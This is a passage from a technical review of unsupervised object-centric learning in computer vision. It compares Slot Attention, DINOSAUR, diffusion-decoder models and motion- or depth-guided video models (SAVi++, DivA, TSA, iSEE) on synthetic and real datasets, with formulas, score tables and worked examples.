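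All the images were 128 by 128 pixels and contained two to six objects, and each dataset had about 10,000 training images. Yang and Yang used the annotated masks to black out the photographs' backgrounds, so the models only had to separate the objects from each other.

One of their seven measures of difficulty, colour similarity, compares only the objects' average colours, so a mug with red and white stripes can count as identical to a plain pink one. For size variation, Yang and Yang draw the smallest upright box around each of an image's $K$ objects and write its width and height as a vector $d_i$:

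$$\text{size variation} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert d_i - d_j\rVert$$

Two objects with 20-by-20 boxes score 0. If the second box measures 50 by 60, the difference is (30, 40) and the score is 50.

The irregularity of the background depends on the $N$ regions that objects cut out of it. Where $A_i$ is the area of a region and $C_i$ is the area of the largest convex shape that fits inside it,

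$$\text{background irregularity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{C_i}{A_i}\right)$$

An L-shaped region of four squares contains a convex strip of three, so it scores 0.25.

On these measures, objects in the photographs had more texture and more irregular outlines than synthetic objects. Objects in the same photograph also had more similar colours and more varied sizes. MOVi-C usually fell in between.

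The next table gives average precision on the sets with black backgrounds. A predicted mask counts as correct if its overlap with a true mask is more than 0.5. Mask R-CNN is a standard network that learns from annotated masks.

| Model | Flat shapes | Tetrominoes | CLEVR | YCB | ScanNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | 45.4 | 25.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| MONet | 69.7 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 3.1 | 24.8 | 11.8 |
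| IODINE | 92.9 | 52.2 | 82.8 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Slot Attention | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 98.4 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 62.9 | 41.4 | 46.0 |

Slot Attention scored above 90 on every synthetic set and below 10 on every set of photographs. The photographs had no cluttered backgrounds, so clutter can't explain the low scores. Mask R-CNN found many of the objects, so the small images still contained enough information to do this, although it had the advantage of weights already trained on COCO.

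With the backgrounds restored, Slot Attention scored 92.6 on CLEVR but 0.0 on YCB, 1.8 on ScanNet and 0.0 on COCO. IODINE scored below 1 on all three sets of photographs. Even Mask R-CNN fell to 11.3 on COCO.

### Making photographs more like renderings

Yang and Yang then edited the photographs to remove one difficulty at a time, and trained new models on each edited set:

1. They painted each object in its own average colour.
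2. They filled in the dents in each object's outline to make it convex.
3. They covered the objects in each image with clearly different textures.
4. They enlarged or shrank the objects to similar sizes.

Each cell below gives average precision on YCB, ScanNet and COCO, in that order.

| Edit | AIR | MONet | IODINE | Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.1 / 24.8 / 11.8 | 1.8 / 10.1 / 4.0 | 9.2 / 5.7 / 0.8 |
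| Flat colours | 4.4 / 2.7 / 2.9 | 55.1 / 31.1 / 34.5 | 76.8 / 64.4 / 42.8 | 39.2 / unclear / 7.2 |
| Convex shapes | 3.6 / 3.3 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 18.3 / 8.7 | 2.5 / 8.3 / 4.2 | 19.1 / 1.9 / 2.6 |
| Distinct textures | 5.9 / 2.9 / 7.4 | 86.5 / 82.9 / 80.0 | 32.4 / 33.2 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 20.5 / 31.8 |
| Similar sizes | 9.8 / 7.1 / 12.9 | 3.7 / 25.4 / 14.5 | 2.5 / 16.9 / 5.5 | 28.9 / 9.4 / 4.4 |
| All except flat colours | 24.6 / 16.7 / 29.4 | 88.4 / 97.8 / 86.9 | 42.3 / 39.1 / 64.3 | 88.6 / 82.6 / 84.2 |
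| All four | 24.8 / 10.0 / 36.4 | 70.8 / 79.2 / 76.2 | 72.4 / 76.1 / 81.4 | 92.0 / 62.7 / 83.7 |

(The published figure for Slot Attention on ScanNet with flat colours repeats the one for unedited images, so it is probably a mistake.)

Flattening the colours helped IODINE most, which fits its tendency to segment ImageNet photographs by colour. Making the shapes convex did little by itself. Distinct textures helped MONet most, raising its score on COCO from 11.8 to 80.0 although the objects kept their real outlines and sizes. Similar sizes helped AIR most, because it otherwise tended to cover one large object with several windows. In Yang and Yang's version, AIR's prior let the scale of its windows vary very little, so equalising the sizes made the photographs fit that prior.

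Yang and Yang conclude that, after all four edits, the models do as well as they do on synthetic scenes. This is true of most of the results, but AIR remained poor throughout, and Slot Attention averaged only 62.7 on ScanNet, with a standard deviation of 25.4 across runs.

Slot Attention did about as well without the flat-colour edit as with all four edits, so texture isn't a problem for it if the objects look different from each other and have simple shapes and similar sizes. The ClevrTex results support this, since deeper encoders handled texture well when each object had its own material.

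These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of CLEVR with COCO, because those datasets differ in many ways, while the edited photographs contain the same objects as the originals in roughly the same places. Changing the objects' appearance and outlines was enough to make the models succeed where they had failed, so their success depends on regularities that the renderer supplies. A model that had learned to find physical objects should not have needed each object to have a different texture.

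The edits also made the task easier in a way that favours this conclusion. Yang and Yang used the true masks to apply them, so giving each object a distinct texture effectively marks the correct segmentation in the image. A method that only grouped similar patches would also improve. The experiment identifies the cues these models use, but it doesn't show whether a different learner could find the objects in the unedited photographs.

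Yang and Yang made similar edits to the backgrounds. When they covered the background with a texture unlike the objects, Slot Attention found the background in 93.8% of YCB images, up from 0.3%. But no background edit or combination of edits raised average precision above 20 for either Slot Attention or IODINE on the three sets of photographs, so finding the background is evidently not enough to separate the objects.

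### How far the failure extends

Models trained from scratch can exceed these low scores. Jia and colleagues trained BO-QSA with a transformer decoder on the same unedited photographs with black backgrounds. Its average precision was 48.0 on YCB, 28.5 on ScanNet and 17.8 on COCO, compared with 9.2, 5.7 and 0.8 for Slot Attention.

The model trained on YCB scored 24.2 on COCO without further training, higher than the version trained on COCO. It apparently learned something about grouping from the household scenes in YCB that also worked on other photographs. COCO's 10,000 training images may also have been too few for such varied scenes.

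Annotations cause some of the apparent failures. On Waymo Open, a collection of real driving videos, Invariant Slot Attention had an FG-ARI of only 39.8 when given one frame at a time. Its slots often covered buildings, trees, traffic signs and road lanes, but only cars and pedestrians count towards the score. Biza and colleagues say that the score did not always match the visible quality of the masks.

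Yang and Yang recommend building more explicit assumptions about objects into the networks. *unMORE* (2025) does this by training a network to predict whether an object is present, where its centre is and how far each point is from its boundary. It reports better segmentation than earlier unsupervised methods on six datasets, including COCO. This is useful progress for segmentation, but the more a designer specifies about objects in advance, the less evidence a model's success provides that it would have found them by itself.

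Still images also lack motion, one of the best cues to which parts belong to the same object. A sofa's cushions and frame may differ in colour and texture, but they move together when someone pushes the sofa. Yang and Yang suggest using motion, or features from networks pretrained on images that mostly show a single object. They acknowledge that the second approach is no longer purely unsupervised, because someone has chosen images with one main object each.

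## Reconstructing pretrained features instead of pixels

DINOSAUR keeps Slot Attention almost unchanged but reconstructs the patch vectors of a pretrained network instead of pixels. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues introduced it in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*. They suspected that a model trained to reconstruct pixels learns mostly about colour, because getting the colours right reduces the error fastest.

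For a COCO photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a frozen DINO network outputs 196 patch vectors of 768 numbers each. Slot Attention groups them into seven slots of 256 numbers. A decoder then predicts all the patch vectors from the slots, and training reduces the squared error

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \lVert y_i - h_i \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is DINO's vector for patch $i$ and $y_i$ is the prediction. The slots contain 1,792 numbers in total and the patch vectors contain 150,528, so the slots can hold only a summary of the patch vectors. The simpler of DINOSAUR's two decoders, which works like a broadcast decoder, also outputs a 14-by-14 mask for each slot.

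A small example shows why the target matters. A mug with one red and one white stripe stands on a red table, and each stripe fills one patch, as does each half of the table. Suppose each slot can predict only one number for all its patches. With red as 1 and white as 0, the four patches have the colours 1, 0, 1 and 1. Suppose also that one of DINO's features is high for crockery and low for furniture, with values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. The squared error for two slots then depends on the target:

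| Grouping | Error on colour | Error on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mug and table | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Red and white | 0 | 0.38 |

For a mug with red and white stripes, the same reconstruction loss favours grouping by stripe when the target is pixels and by whole mug when the target is pretrained features. DINOSAUR doesn't have to learn to group the red and white stripes, because the pretrained network already gives them similar vectors. But a second mug beside the first would have similar vectors too, so similarity alone doesn't separate the two mugs.

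Seitzer and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from using DINO features as the target rather than as the input. When they used DINO features as input and pixels as the target, the model produced striped masks, whether or not they kept the DINO network frozen. With DINO features as the target, an ordinary convolutional encoder trained from scratch reached an FG-ARI of 40.9 on COCO, about the same as the 40.5 with a frozen DINO encoder.

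### What DINO learns from crops

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained DINO without labels, using a student and a teacher network of the same design. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the default procedure, which takes two large crops from each photograph, each covering at least 32% of the image, and eight small ones, each covering between 5% and 32%. The teacher receives only the large crops, and the student receives all ten.

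Each network turns a crop into probabilities over a set of categories that have no preset meaning. Training adjusts the student to reduce

$$L = -\sum_c p_T(c)\,\log p_S(c)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's output for one crop and $p_S$ is the student's output for a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The method also centres the teacher's outputs around their running average, which helps to stop both networks from giving the same answer for every image. DINOv2 adds a second task, in which the student has to match the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student.

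DINO may learn about objects from its training photographs, since its loss has no term for objects. It was trained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs with one main subject. If a photograph shows one dog in the middle, the loss pushes the network to produce the same output for a small crop of the dog's ear and a large crop of its body, which encourages the network to give the dog's parts related features. In a busy street scene, the small crop might contain a bicycle and the large one mostly shopfronts, and the same loss would push their outputs together.

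However, the target network doesn't have to be trained by matching crops. Seitzer and colleagues also used targets from three other self-supervised networks, including MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches. With an encoder trained from scratch, FG-ARI on COCO was 37.7 for MAE and between 40.4 and 40.9 for the others. With a frozen MAE encoder, it was 42.3, the highest in the comparison. This is surprising because Li and colleagues, using a probe, found little information in such a network about which patches belong together. Slot Attention may extract information that the probe missed, though segmenting an image into compact regions is also enough to get part of the score.

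Training on category labels worked less well. With the same architecture and a transformer decoder, mBO on COCO was 26.3 for a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and 31.6 for DINO. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports a similar gap without slots. Masks made from attention maps overlapped Pascal's objects by 45.9% for DINO and 27.3% for a network trained on labels. DINOSAUR therefore doesn't depend on category labels or on one self-supervised task. But all the networks that Seitzer and colleagues compared were trained on ImageNet, so the results may depend on its photographs.

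### DINOSAUR's scores

K-means clustering of the DINO vectors in each image is a useful baseline that needs no further training. SLATE, like Slot Attention, learns from the images alone.

| Method | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 43.8 | 26.2 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| SLATE | 43.6 | 26.5 | 44.4 | 23.6 |
| k-means on DINO vectors | 48.9 | 38.5 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
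| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

On MOVi-C, k-means matches DINOSAUR on overlap, so the pretrained features account for most of the improvement in overlap. DINOSAUR's main advantage there is separating neighbouring objects.

On photographs, DINOSAUR's masks were still far from accurate, but they were much better than those of Slot Attention, which had done no better than plain blocks. DINOSAUR's mBO was 27.7 on COCO with the simpler decoder and 44.0 on Pascal with the transformer decoder, compared with 17.2 and 24.6 for Slot Attention.

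### Fine-tuning and transfer

When Seitzer and colleagues fine-tuned DINOSAUR's pretrained encoder, the slots stopped focusing on objects. The same network supplied both the input and the targets, so training could reduce the error by making the targets easier to predict. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues solved this in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) by computing the targets with a frozen copy of the network and fine-tuning another copy as the encoder.

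On COCO, fine-tuning raised FG-ARI from 42.5 to 46.5. The final model, FT-DINOSAUR, also trains briefly on larger images, which gives it a grid of 37 by 37 patches instead of 16 by 16. It reached an FG-ARI of 48.8 and an mBO of 36.3.

Fine-tuning also changed the features. In the original DINOv2 features, the strongest patterns often corresponded to a category, such as all the human heads in an image. After fine-tuning, they tended to separate individuals and join the parts of each one. The FG-ARI score for k-means on the features rose from 27.4 to 34.0. The training used no labels for individuals, so the improvement came from training the features to pass through a small number of slots. This is some evidence for the natural-units reading, although the type of decoder used already tends to separate individuals.

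Didolkar and colleagues then tested models on datasets they had not been trained on. DINOSAUR models trained on photographs also worked well on rendered scenes, but those trained on rendered scenes did poorly on photographs. On MOVi-C and YCB, FT-DINOSAUR trained on COCO outperformed versions trained on those datasets. The COCO-trained model averaged an FG-ARI of 67.8 and an mBO of 42.5 across the unseen datasets.

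DINOSAUR's score on COCO levelled off at about 8,000 training images, and its scores on other datasets at about 16,000. The slots seem to learn a fairly general way of grouping features, while most of the knowledge about particular things comes from pretraining.

### Diffusion decoders and current scores

Several newer models, like Slot-RAE, use a diffusion decoder, which learns to remove noise. To train Slot-RAE, Chapin and colleagues mix DINOv3's clean patch vectors $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

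$$h_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,h + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The decoder predicts $\epsilon$ from the noisy vectors $h_t$ and the slots. The noisy vectors contain most of the information about the scene when $a_t$ is close to 1 but almost none when it is close to 0, so the decoder then has to rely on the slots. A separate frozen network can turn the denoised vectors into a picture.

Other diffusion models work on compressed images. SlotDiffusion trains its own diffusion decoder, while Stable-LSD, CODA and GLASS build on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures. GLASS also uses an automatic captioner. The table gives mBO on COCO. The figures for SPOT and FT-DINOSAUR come from their own papers, and the rest come from the comparison by Chapin and colleagues.

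| Model | Target | Uses a generator trained on captions | mBO, objects | mBO, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Pixels | No | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Stable-LSD | Compressed image | Yes | 25.9 | 30.0 |
| SlotDiffusion | Compressed image | No | 31.0 | 35.0 |
| Slot-RAE | DINOv3 features | No | 32.3 | 38.1 |
| DINOSAUR, transformer decoder | DINOv2 features | No | 33.3 | 41.2 |
| SPOT | DINO features | No | 34.7 | 44.3 |
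| FT-DINOSAUR | DINOv2 features | No | 36.3 | Not reported |
| CODA | Compressed image | Yes | 36.6 | 41.4 |
| GLASS | Compressed image | Yes | 40.6 | 48.5 |

Small score differences between papers mean little, since Kakogeorgiou and colleagues list Stable-LSD at 30.4 instead of 25.9. GLASS has the highest score, but it uses captions that name objects, so its result is weaker evidence of what a learner would find without human descriptions.

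Slot-RAE's strength is generating images. Its Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) for reconstructed COCO images was 10.1, compared with 14.0 for CODA and 21.5 for GLASS. For scenes that combine slots from different photographs, it was 50.0, compared with 53.6 and 56.0. Training took two days, compared with four to ten for the three models built on Stable Diffusion.

Replacing DINOv2 features with the newer DINOv3 features raised mBO from 29.1 to 32.3 for Slot-RAE but lowered it from 33.3 to 29.3 for DINOSAUR's transformer decoder. This suggests that the newer features don't simply make objects clearer, since that should have improved both scores.

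Adding a feature target can also help a model that reconstructs images. In their 2026 evaluation of slot models, Singh and colleagues gave Stable-LSD a second decoder that reconstructs DINOv2 features. On photographs with masks for the objects mentioned in questions, Stable-LSD's mIoU rose from 47.9 to 55.8. They also tested a model with vector-quantised targets, which replace each patch's vector with the closest match from a learned list. It scored 48.5 on the same photographs, while DINOSAUR scored 48.0 with DINOv2 features and 50.5 with the original DINO features, so quantising the targets made no clear difference to segmentation.

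### The remaining errors

On photographs, DINOSAUR often puts similar things in the same slot, especially with its transformer decoder. To check whether this also happens on rendered scenes, Seitzer and colleagues tested a model trained on MOVi-C on images that each contained several copies of a single object. FG-ARI was 68.1, close to the usual 68.6, so reconstructing pretrained features doesn't always lead a model to merge objects of the same kind. However, this model used the simpler decoder, and the copies were scattered around the scene, so the model could separate them by position.

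The number of slots still affects how the model divides a scene into objects. On MOVi-E, reducing it from 24 to 11 raised FG-ARI from 65.1 to 79.3, because the model split fewer objects, but lowered mBO from 35.5 to 32.7. On COCO, 7 slots worked best for matching classes and 9 to 11 for matching individual objects. DINOSAUR grouped related objects when it had too few slots and divided objects into parts when it had too many. In one example from *When Slots Compete*, a DINOSAUR slot covered two people and part of their boat, while the version with slot merging gave each person a separate slot.

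Small objects are another weakness. On KITTI's driving scenes, DINOSAUR had an FG-ARI of 70.3 but an mBO of only 19.4. It found the large nearby cars but grouped many distant objects with houses. Slot-RAE made a different error in one image edit, where removing a person's slot left the person's hands floating in the picture.

### Objects in the scene or in the photographer's frame

One interpretation is that pretraining on natural images produces features that make objects easier to identify than pixels do. A striped mug has no uniform colour, but its parts appear together in many photographs, and a network can learn this without labels. The similar results from different self-supervised tasks support this interpretation, as does the transfer from photographs to renderings. A model that depended only on how photographers compose pictures should have trouble with household objects thrown together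 by a physics simulator.

The other interpretation is that pretraining replaces regularities from the renderer with regularities from the choices of photographers and dataset builders. People usually point a camera at something they already regard as one thing, and ImageNet's builders selected pictures by category. COCO's annotators outlined objects from 80 chosen categories, so models score higher when they agree with similar human choices. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners will find the same units independently, but a network trained on pictures that people framed and selected is not independent of people.

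Both interpretations are probably partly right. The experiments with pixel targets show that pretrained features contain grouping information that Slot Attention could not learn from colours alone. The results with MAE make it unlikely that this information comes only from matching crops of a centred subject. But the comparison of training tasks used the same photographs throughout, and DINOv2 changed the training task as well as the network, so neither isolates the effect of the photographs. A better test would train the same self-supervised network once on ImageNet and once on footage from a camera that nobody aimed, such as one on a wandering robot, and use each version's features as DINOSAUR's target. If the slots found objects equally well with both, the photographers' framing could not be the reason they find them.

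## Motion and depth as cues for grouping

Video offers a grouping cue that depends less on how people frame photographs. When someone slides a mug across a table, its red and white stripes move together while the table stays still. People tend to perceive things that move together as one thing, which Gestalt psychologists called the principle of *common fate*. Most methods measure the movement as *optical flow*, the displacement of each pixel between frames. A renderer can export this flow exactly, but for real video a separate network has to estimate it.

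Suppose two square patches of the same brick texture are side by side, each covering 100 pixels. In a single frame they look like one brick rectangle. By the next frame, the left patch has moved up by 2 pixels and the right patch down by 1, so their flow vectors are (0, 2) and (0, −1). If each slot can predict only one velocity, one slot per patch reproduces the flow exactly. A single slot for both would predict the average, (0, 0.5), which is off by 1.5 pixels everywhere and gives a total squared error of 200 × 1.5² = 450. Using one slot for the top half of the rectangle and another for the bottom half would give the same total error, because each half contains equal parts of both patches.

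Common fate fails in several ordinary situations. A cup at rest has zero flow, and so does the table under it. A cup on a moving tray has the same velocity as the tray. A person's forearm and upper arm move differently, although they belong to one body.

Camera motion makes everything in the image move, and nearer things move further. If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels shifts sideways by 10 centimetres, a cup 2 metres away moves 25 pixels and a wall 10 metres away moves 5. The cup's motion still distinguishes it from the wall, but the floor between them moves by amounts that range continuously from 25 pixels down to 5.

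### SAVi and the first-frame hints

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed et al., 2021) introduced SAVi, which carries its slots from frame to frame. Slot Attention updates the slots with each new frame's features. A transformer then exchanges information among the slots and predicts their starting values for the next frame. A spatial broadcast decoder predicts a mask and optical flow from each slot, and training reduces the squared error in the flow. The encoder receives only colour frames, so a trained model can also segment scenes in which nothing moves.

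Starting from the previous frame's slots helps keep each object in the same slot. On CATER, a set of rendered videos of moving CLEVR-like solids, SAVi had an FG-ARI of 92.8 even when it reconstructed pixels instead of flow, while Slot Attention, applied to each frame separately, scored 7.3. The video version of FG-ARI treats an object's pixels in all frames as one group, so a model loses points whenever an object changes slots.

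To help SAVi with harder videos, Kipf and colleagues gave it a mask, a box or just a centre point for each object in the first frame. The videos came from MOVi++, which has scanned objects and photographic backgrounds like those of MOVi-C. With centre points, SAVi's FG-ARI was 78.3 and its mIoU was 43.5. K-means clustering of the flow and pixel positions, starting from the same points, scored only 32.6 and 9.3. SAVi had evidently learned more about objects than the flow directly shows.

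Kipf and colleagues then removed the flow target and the hints in turn. On simple solids, SAVi did as well when it reconstructed pixels as when it predicted flow. On MOVi++, it failed to find meaningful objects when it reconstructed pixels, even with bounding boxes in the first frame. Estimated flow worked about as well as exact flow. Removing the hints also lowered the scores significantly, although centre-point hints could be off by about 20% of an object's size with little effect on the scores. With neither flow nor hints, the slots covered fixed rectangles or stripes of the image.

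The hints also influenced what SAVi treated as one object. The dataset treats a pair of green toy fists as a single object. SAVi tracked the fists with one slot when given one box around both, and with two slots when given a box for each. This flexibility is useful, but because of it, SAVi's scores with hints are not evidence that motion alone determines what it groups into an object.

### SAVi++ and depth

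*SAVi++* adds depth to the training target to help with static objects and moving cameras. A cup at rest has no flow of its own, but it is nearer to the camera than the wall behind it. Depth helps less at the cup's base, which is as far away as the table beneath it. The model predicts log(1 + d), where d is the distance in metres, so differences in distance count for more near the camera. The target changes by 0.41 between 1 and 2 metres, but by 0.05 between 20 and 21 metres. The model also has a larger encoder than SAVi and trains on randomly cropped videos.

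All the methods in this table received information about the objects' positions in the first frame:

| Method | FG-ARI, MOVi-C | FG-ARI, MOVi-D | FG-ARI, MOVi-E | mIoU, MOVi-C | mIoU, MOVi-D | mIoU, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first-frame boxes | 11.8 | 68.0 | 54.7 | 12.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 |
| K-means on flow and depth | 26.6 | 35.9 | 34.8 | 10.6 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| SAVi | 77.6 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 43.1 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
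| SAVi++ | 81.9 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 45.2 | 48.3 | 47.1 |

SAVi's scores on MOVi-D and MOVi-E are much higher here than in the tests by Greff and colleagues, but they are no better overall than copying the boxes. Even SAVi++ beats the copied boxes by only 5.5 points of mIoU on MOVi-D, where most objects never move. Its 32.9-point lead on MOVi-C is better evidence that it tracks objects.

In the ablations, the depth target mattered most on MOVi-E, where camera motion makes flow hard to predict. A version trained only on depth still segmented accurately, especially on MOVi-D and MOVi-E. Common fate was therefore not necessary to segment these crowded, mostly static scenes.

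The same approach works to some extent on Waymo Open's driving videos. The depth comes from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances at scattered points, and the training loss ignores pixels without a measurement. SAVi++ predicted boxes with an average overlap of 49.7, compared with 44.3 for copying the first-frame boxes and 67.6 for a supervised model. The original SAVi scored only 10.3 with the same depth target, so depth was not enough without the larger encoder and the cropped videos. Random errors of up to 40 centimetres (one standard deviation) in the LiDAR distances did little harm.

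### Learning about still objects from moving ones

A network could learn what a car looks like from moving cars, without human labels, and then recognise parked ones. Several methods therefore extract masks from motion and use them to train a network that segments single images.

*Unsupervised Object Learning via Common Fate* (Tangemann, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) divides the task into three stages. A motion segmenter first tracks points through a video and groups those that move alike. A variational autoencoder then learns to output an object's appearance and mask from a cropped image. Its loss ignores pixels that belong to neighbouring objects, so the autoencoder can fill in an object's hidden parts without penalty. The last stage places generated objects on a generated background, and can produce scenes more crowded than any in the training videos.

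Motion masks based on common fate were tested on Fishbowl, a set of 20,000 training videos from a rendered aquarium. With the best flow estimator, the masks had an average overlap of 0.365 with the fish and 0.934 with the background. With the other estimators, the overlap with the fish was between 0.243 and 0.318. Common fate therefore gave only rough masks for individual fish, even in simulated video.

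In *Discovering Objects That Can Move* (2022), Bao, Tokmakov and colleagues used motion masks to guide the slots directly. According to Kara and colleagues, who built their background slot on this method, it pairs each motion mask with a slot and trains that slot's attention to match the mask. The remaining slots can find objects that have no mask. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) states that the optical flow can come from the renderer or from standard estimation software.

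A follow-up, *Object Discovery from Motion-Guided Tokens* (2023), reported less accurate outlines when the motion masks were estimated. Its model also missed some objects in KITTI's real driving scenes.

Kara and colleagues define an object as anything that could move independently, which includes a parked car. Their loss for learning the foreground treats moving pixels as examples of objects, without treating still pixels as definite counterexamples:

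$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \log W_i + \frac{\alpha}{N_s}\sum_j W_j$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 at pixels that belong to a moving object and 0 elsewhere, and $W_i$ is how strongly the network marks pixel $i$ as foreground. The second sum covers the $N_s$ pixels without motion and keeps the network from marking the whole image. Marking a parked car as foreground adds a small penalty to this sum, but the network tends to do so anyway because the car looks like the moving ones.

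Lahlali and colleagues extended motion guidance to LiDAR with xMOD, which trains one network on camera images and another on LiDAR points. Each network has a teacher, a slowly updated copy of itself whose masks help train the other network. The camera can then supply examples that LiDAR misses because a surface reflects poorly, and LiDAR can supply examples that the camera misses in dark scenes. xMOD raised F1@50 by 8.7 to 15.1 points over the best earlier image-based method on three datasets.

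### Spelke segments

A *Spelke object*, named after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, is a collection of physical stuff that moves together. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) used this definition to train a network called EISEN in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*. EISEN learns from motion which pairs of pixels in a still image belong together, then turns those pairwise links into segments. When a robot arm moves a block, both have similar motion, which makes them hard to separate. Once EISEN has learned to segment the arm, it can discount the arm's motion and assign what remains to the block. EISEN substantially outperformed earlier self-supervised methods on synthetic scenes and real robot images.

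In *Discovering and Using Spelke Segments*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025) used predicted motion instead of observed motion. Their model, SpelkeNet, learns to predict how a scene might move. To segment a photograph, they apply many virtual pokes to a point and group the pixels that the model predicts will move with it. Poking a cup's handle, for example, should move the whole cup but not the table. On their benchmark of such segments, SpelkeNet outperformed Segment Anything, a widely used network trained on annotated masks. This is encouraging for the natural-units reading, although people still had to decide which segments to include in the benchmark.

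### Divided Attention

*Divided Attention* (Lao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines an object as a region whose flow cannot be predicted from its surroundings. Its model, DivA, needs flow as input, unlike SAVi. DivA compresses the flow into slots and gives the decoder the colour image as context, so the slots don't have to store every detail of an outline.

A second decoder acts as an adversary and tries to reconstruct the whole flow field from a single slot. For $n$ slots, the loss is

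$$\ell = \Big\|u - \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\hat u_i\Big\| - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-m_i)\,\|u-\tilde u_i\|$$

where $u$ is the true flow, $\hat u_i$ is the main decoder's prediction from slot $i$, and $\tilde u_i$ is the adversary's. The main network lowers this loss by predicting the flow accurately while making the adversary's predictions wrong outside each slot's mask. A slot that described two independently moving cars would help the adversary to predict both, so training favours separate slots.

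On FBMS-59, a set of real videos with several labelled objects, DivA with four slots had an average overlap of 42.5, compared with 19.3 for Slot Attention with the same number. The image-conditioned decoder accounted for most of the gain, since Slot Attention with that decoder reached 41.0. On DAVIS, where each video has one labelled moving object, DivA scored 72.4. Lao and colleagues point out that when an image has a single dominant object, the person who framed it has arguably already solved the discovery problem, so FBMS-59 is the more informative test.

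DivA can also merge separate objects that move alike. In one video, it put a car and a bus in the same segment because they were travelling together. Their motions would eventually diverge, but DivA works from one image and its flow, so it cannot use what happens later.

### Keeping the same slot over time

Most recent video models reconstruct pretrained features instead of flow, and use time mainly to keep each object in the same slot. One of them, SlotContrast, was introduced by Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues in 2025. Its extra loss, as Grigore, Madan and colleagues (2025) set it out in *SlotMatch*, is low when a slot resembles itself in the next frame more than it resembles other slots:

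$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(s_t, s_{t+1})/\tau)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(\text{sim}(s_t, s')/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the slots in the training batch, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a slot has only two candidate continuations. If the slot's similarity is 0.9 to its own next state and 0.7 to the other slot, the loss is 0.13. If the two objects swap slots, the similarities swap too and the loss rises to 2.13.

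Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) report in *TSA* that SlotContrast had an mBO of 27.7 on MOVi-C, compared with 16.1 for VideoSAUR, an earlier model that also reconstructs pretrained features.

The contrastive loss doesn't solve the problem of hidden objects. Because Slot Attention gives every slot a full-strength update, a slot whose object has disappeared takes in whatever is visible instead. The slot for a person behind a boat may therefore start to describe the boat. TSA (Temporal Slot Activation) gives each slot an activation $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and updates it by

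$$s_t = \alpha\,\tilde s_t + (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}$$

where $\tilde s_t$ is the state that Slot Attention proposes. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the slot keeps 95% of its old state. The same number reduces the slot's influence on the decoder, and a penalty on the average activation encourages the model to switch off slots it doesn't need.

On OVIS, a set of long real videos with heavy occlusion, TSA raised FG-ARI from 34.4 to 61.2. HOTA, a tracking score that falls when masks are poor or objects change identity, rose from 8.1 to 36.2. On the short MOVi-C and MOVi-E videos, HOTA rose by 1 point or less.

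On OVIS, TSA also outperformed earlier models on objects that were never hidden, with a HOTA of 36.6 compared with 7.2 for the best of them, so surviving occlusion can't explain the whole gain. Switching off surplus slots probably helps too, since Nguyen and colleagues allowed 22 slots per video and the penalty on activating slots accounted for much of the improvement.

*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) addresses object permanence, which means keeping track of an object's identity and position while it is hidden. The model compares the attention a slot receives with the highest level it received earlier in the video. If attention near the object's last position drops far enough, the model freezes the part of the slot that describes appearance. A separate component keeps updating the position, and its only training signal is where objects reappear.

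One test of iSEE used LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which cones can cover an object and carry it away. With a static camera, iSEE returned 86% of reappearing objects to their original slots, compared with 32% for SlotContrast. Adding only the attention test to SlotContrast raised its figure to 78%. iSEE also scored 80.9 at locating hidden objects, close to the 85.0 of a tracker trained with boxes, identities and visibility labels.

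Results on real video were weaker. iSEE returned cars to their original slots after 48.4% of occlusions on KITTI, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for the supervised tracker. Paudel and colleagues also found that a slot can switch to a similar-looking object while the object it was tracking is hidden.

Sabri and colleagues argue that most of these temporal components are unnecessary. They trained their model on single images, without predicting the next frame's slots or using a loss that compares frames, and it still scored well above earlier video models on YouTube-VIS. The decoder seems to explain most of the lead, because VideoSAUR with the same kind of decoder and its temporal components still in place reached an mBO of 59.8, only 3 points below their model. When the component that predicts the next slots was removed from that version of VideoSAUR, mBO fell to 43.7, so temporal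 components can be important to a model trained with them.

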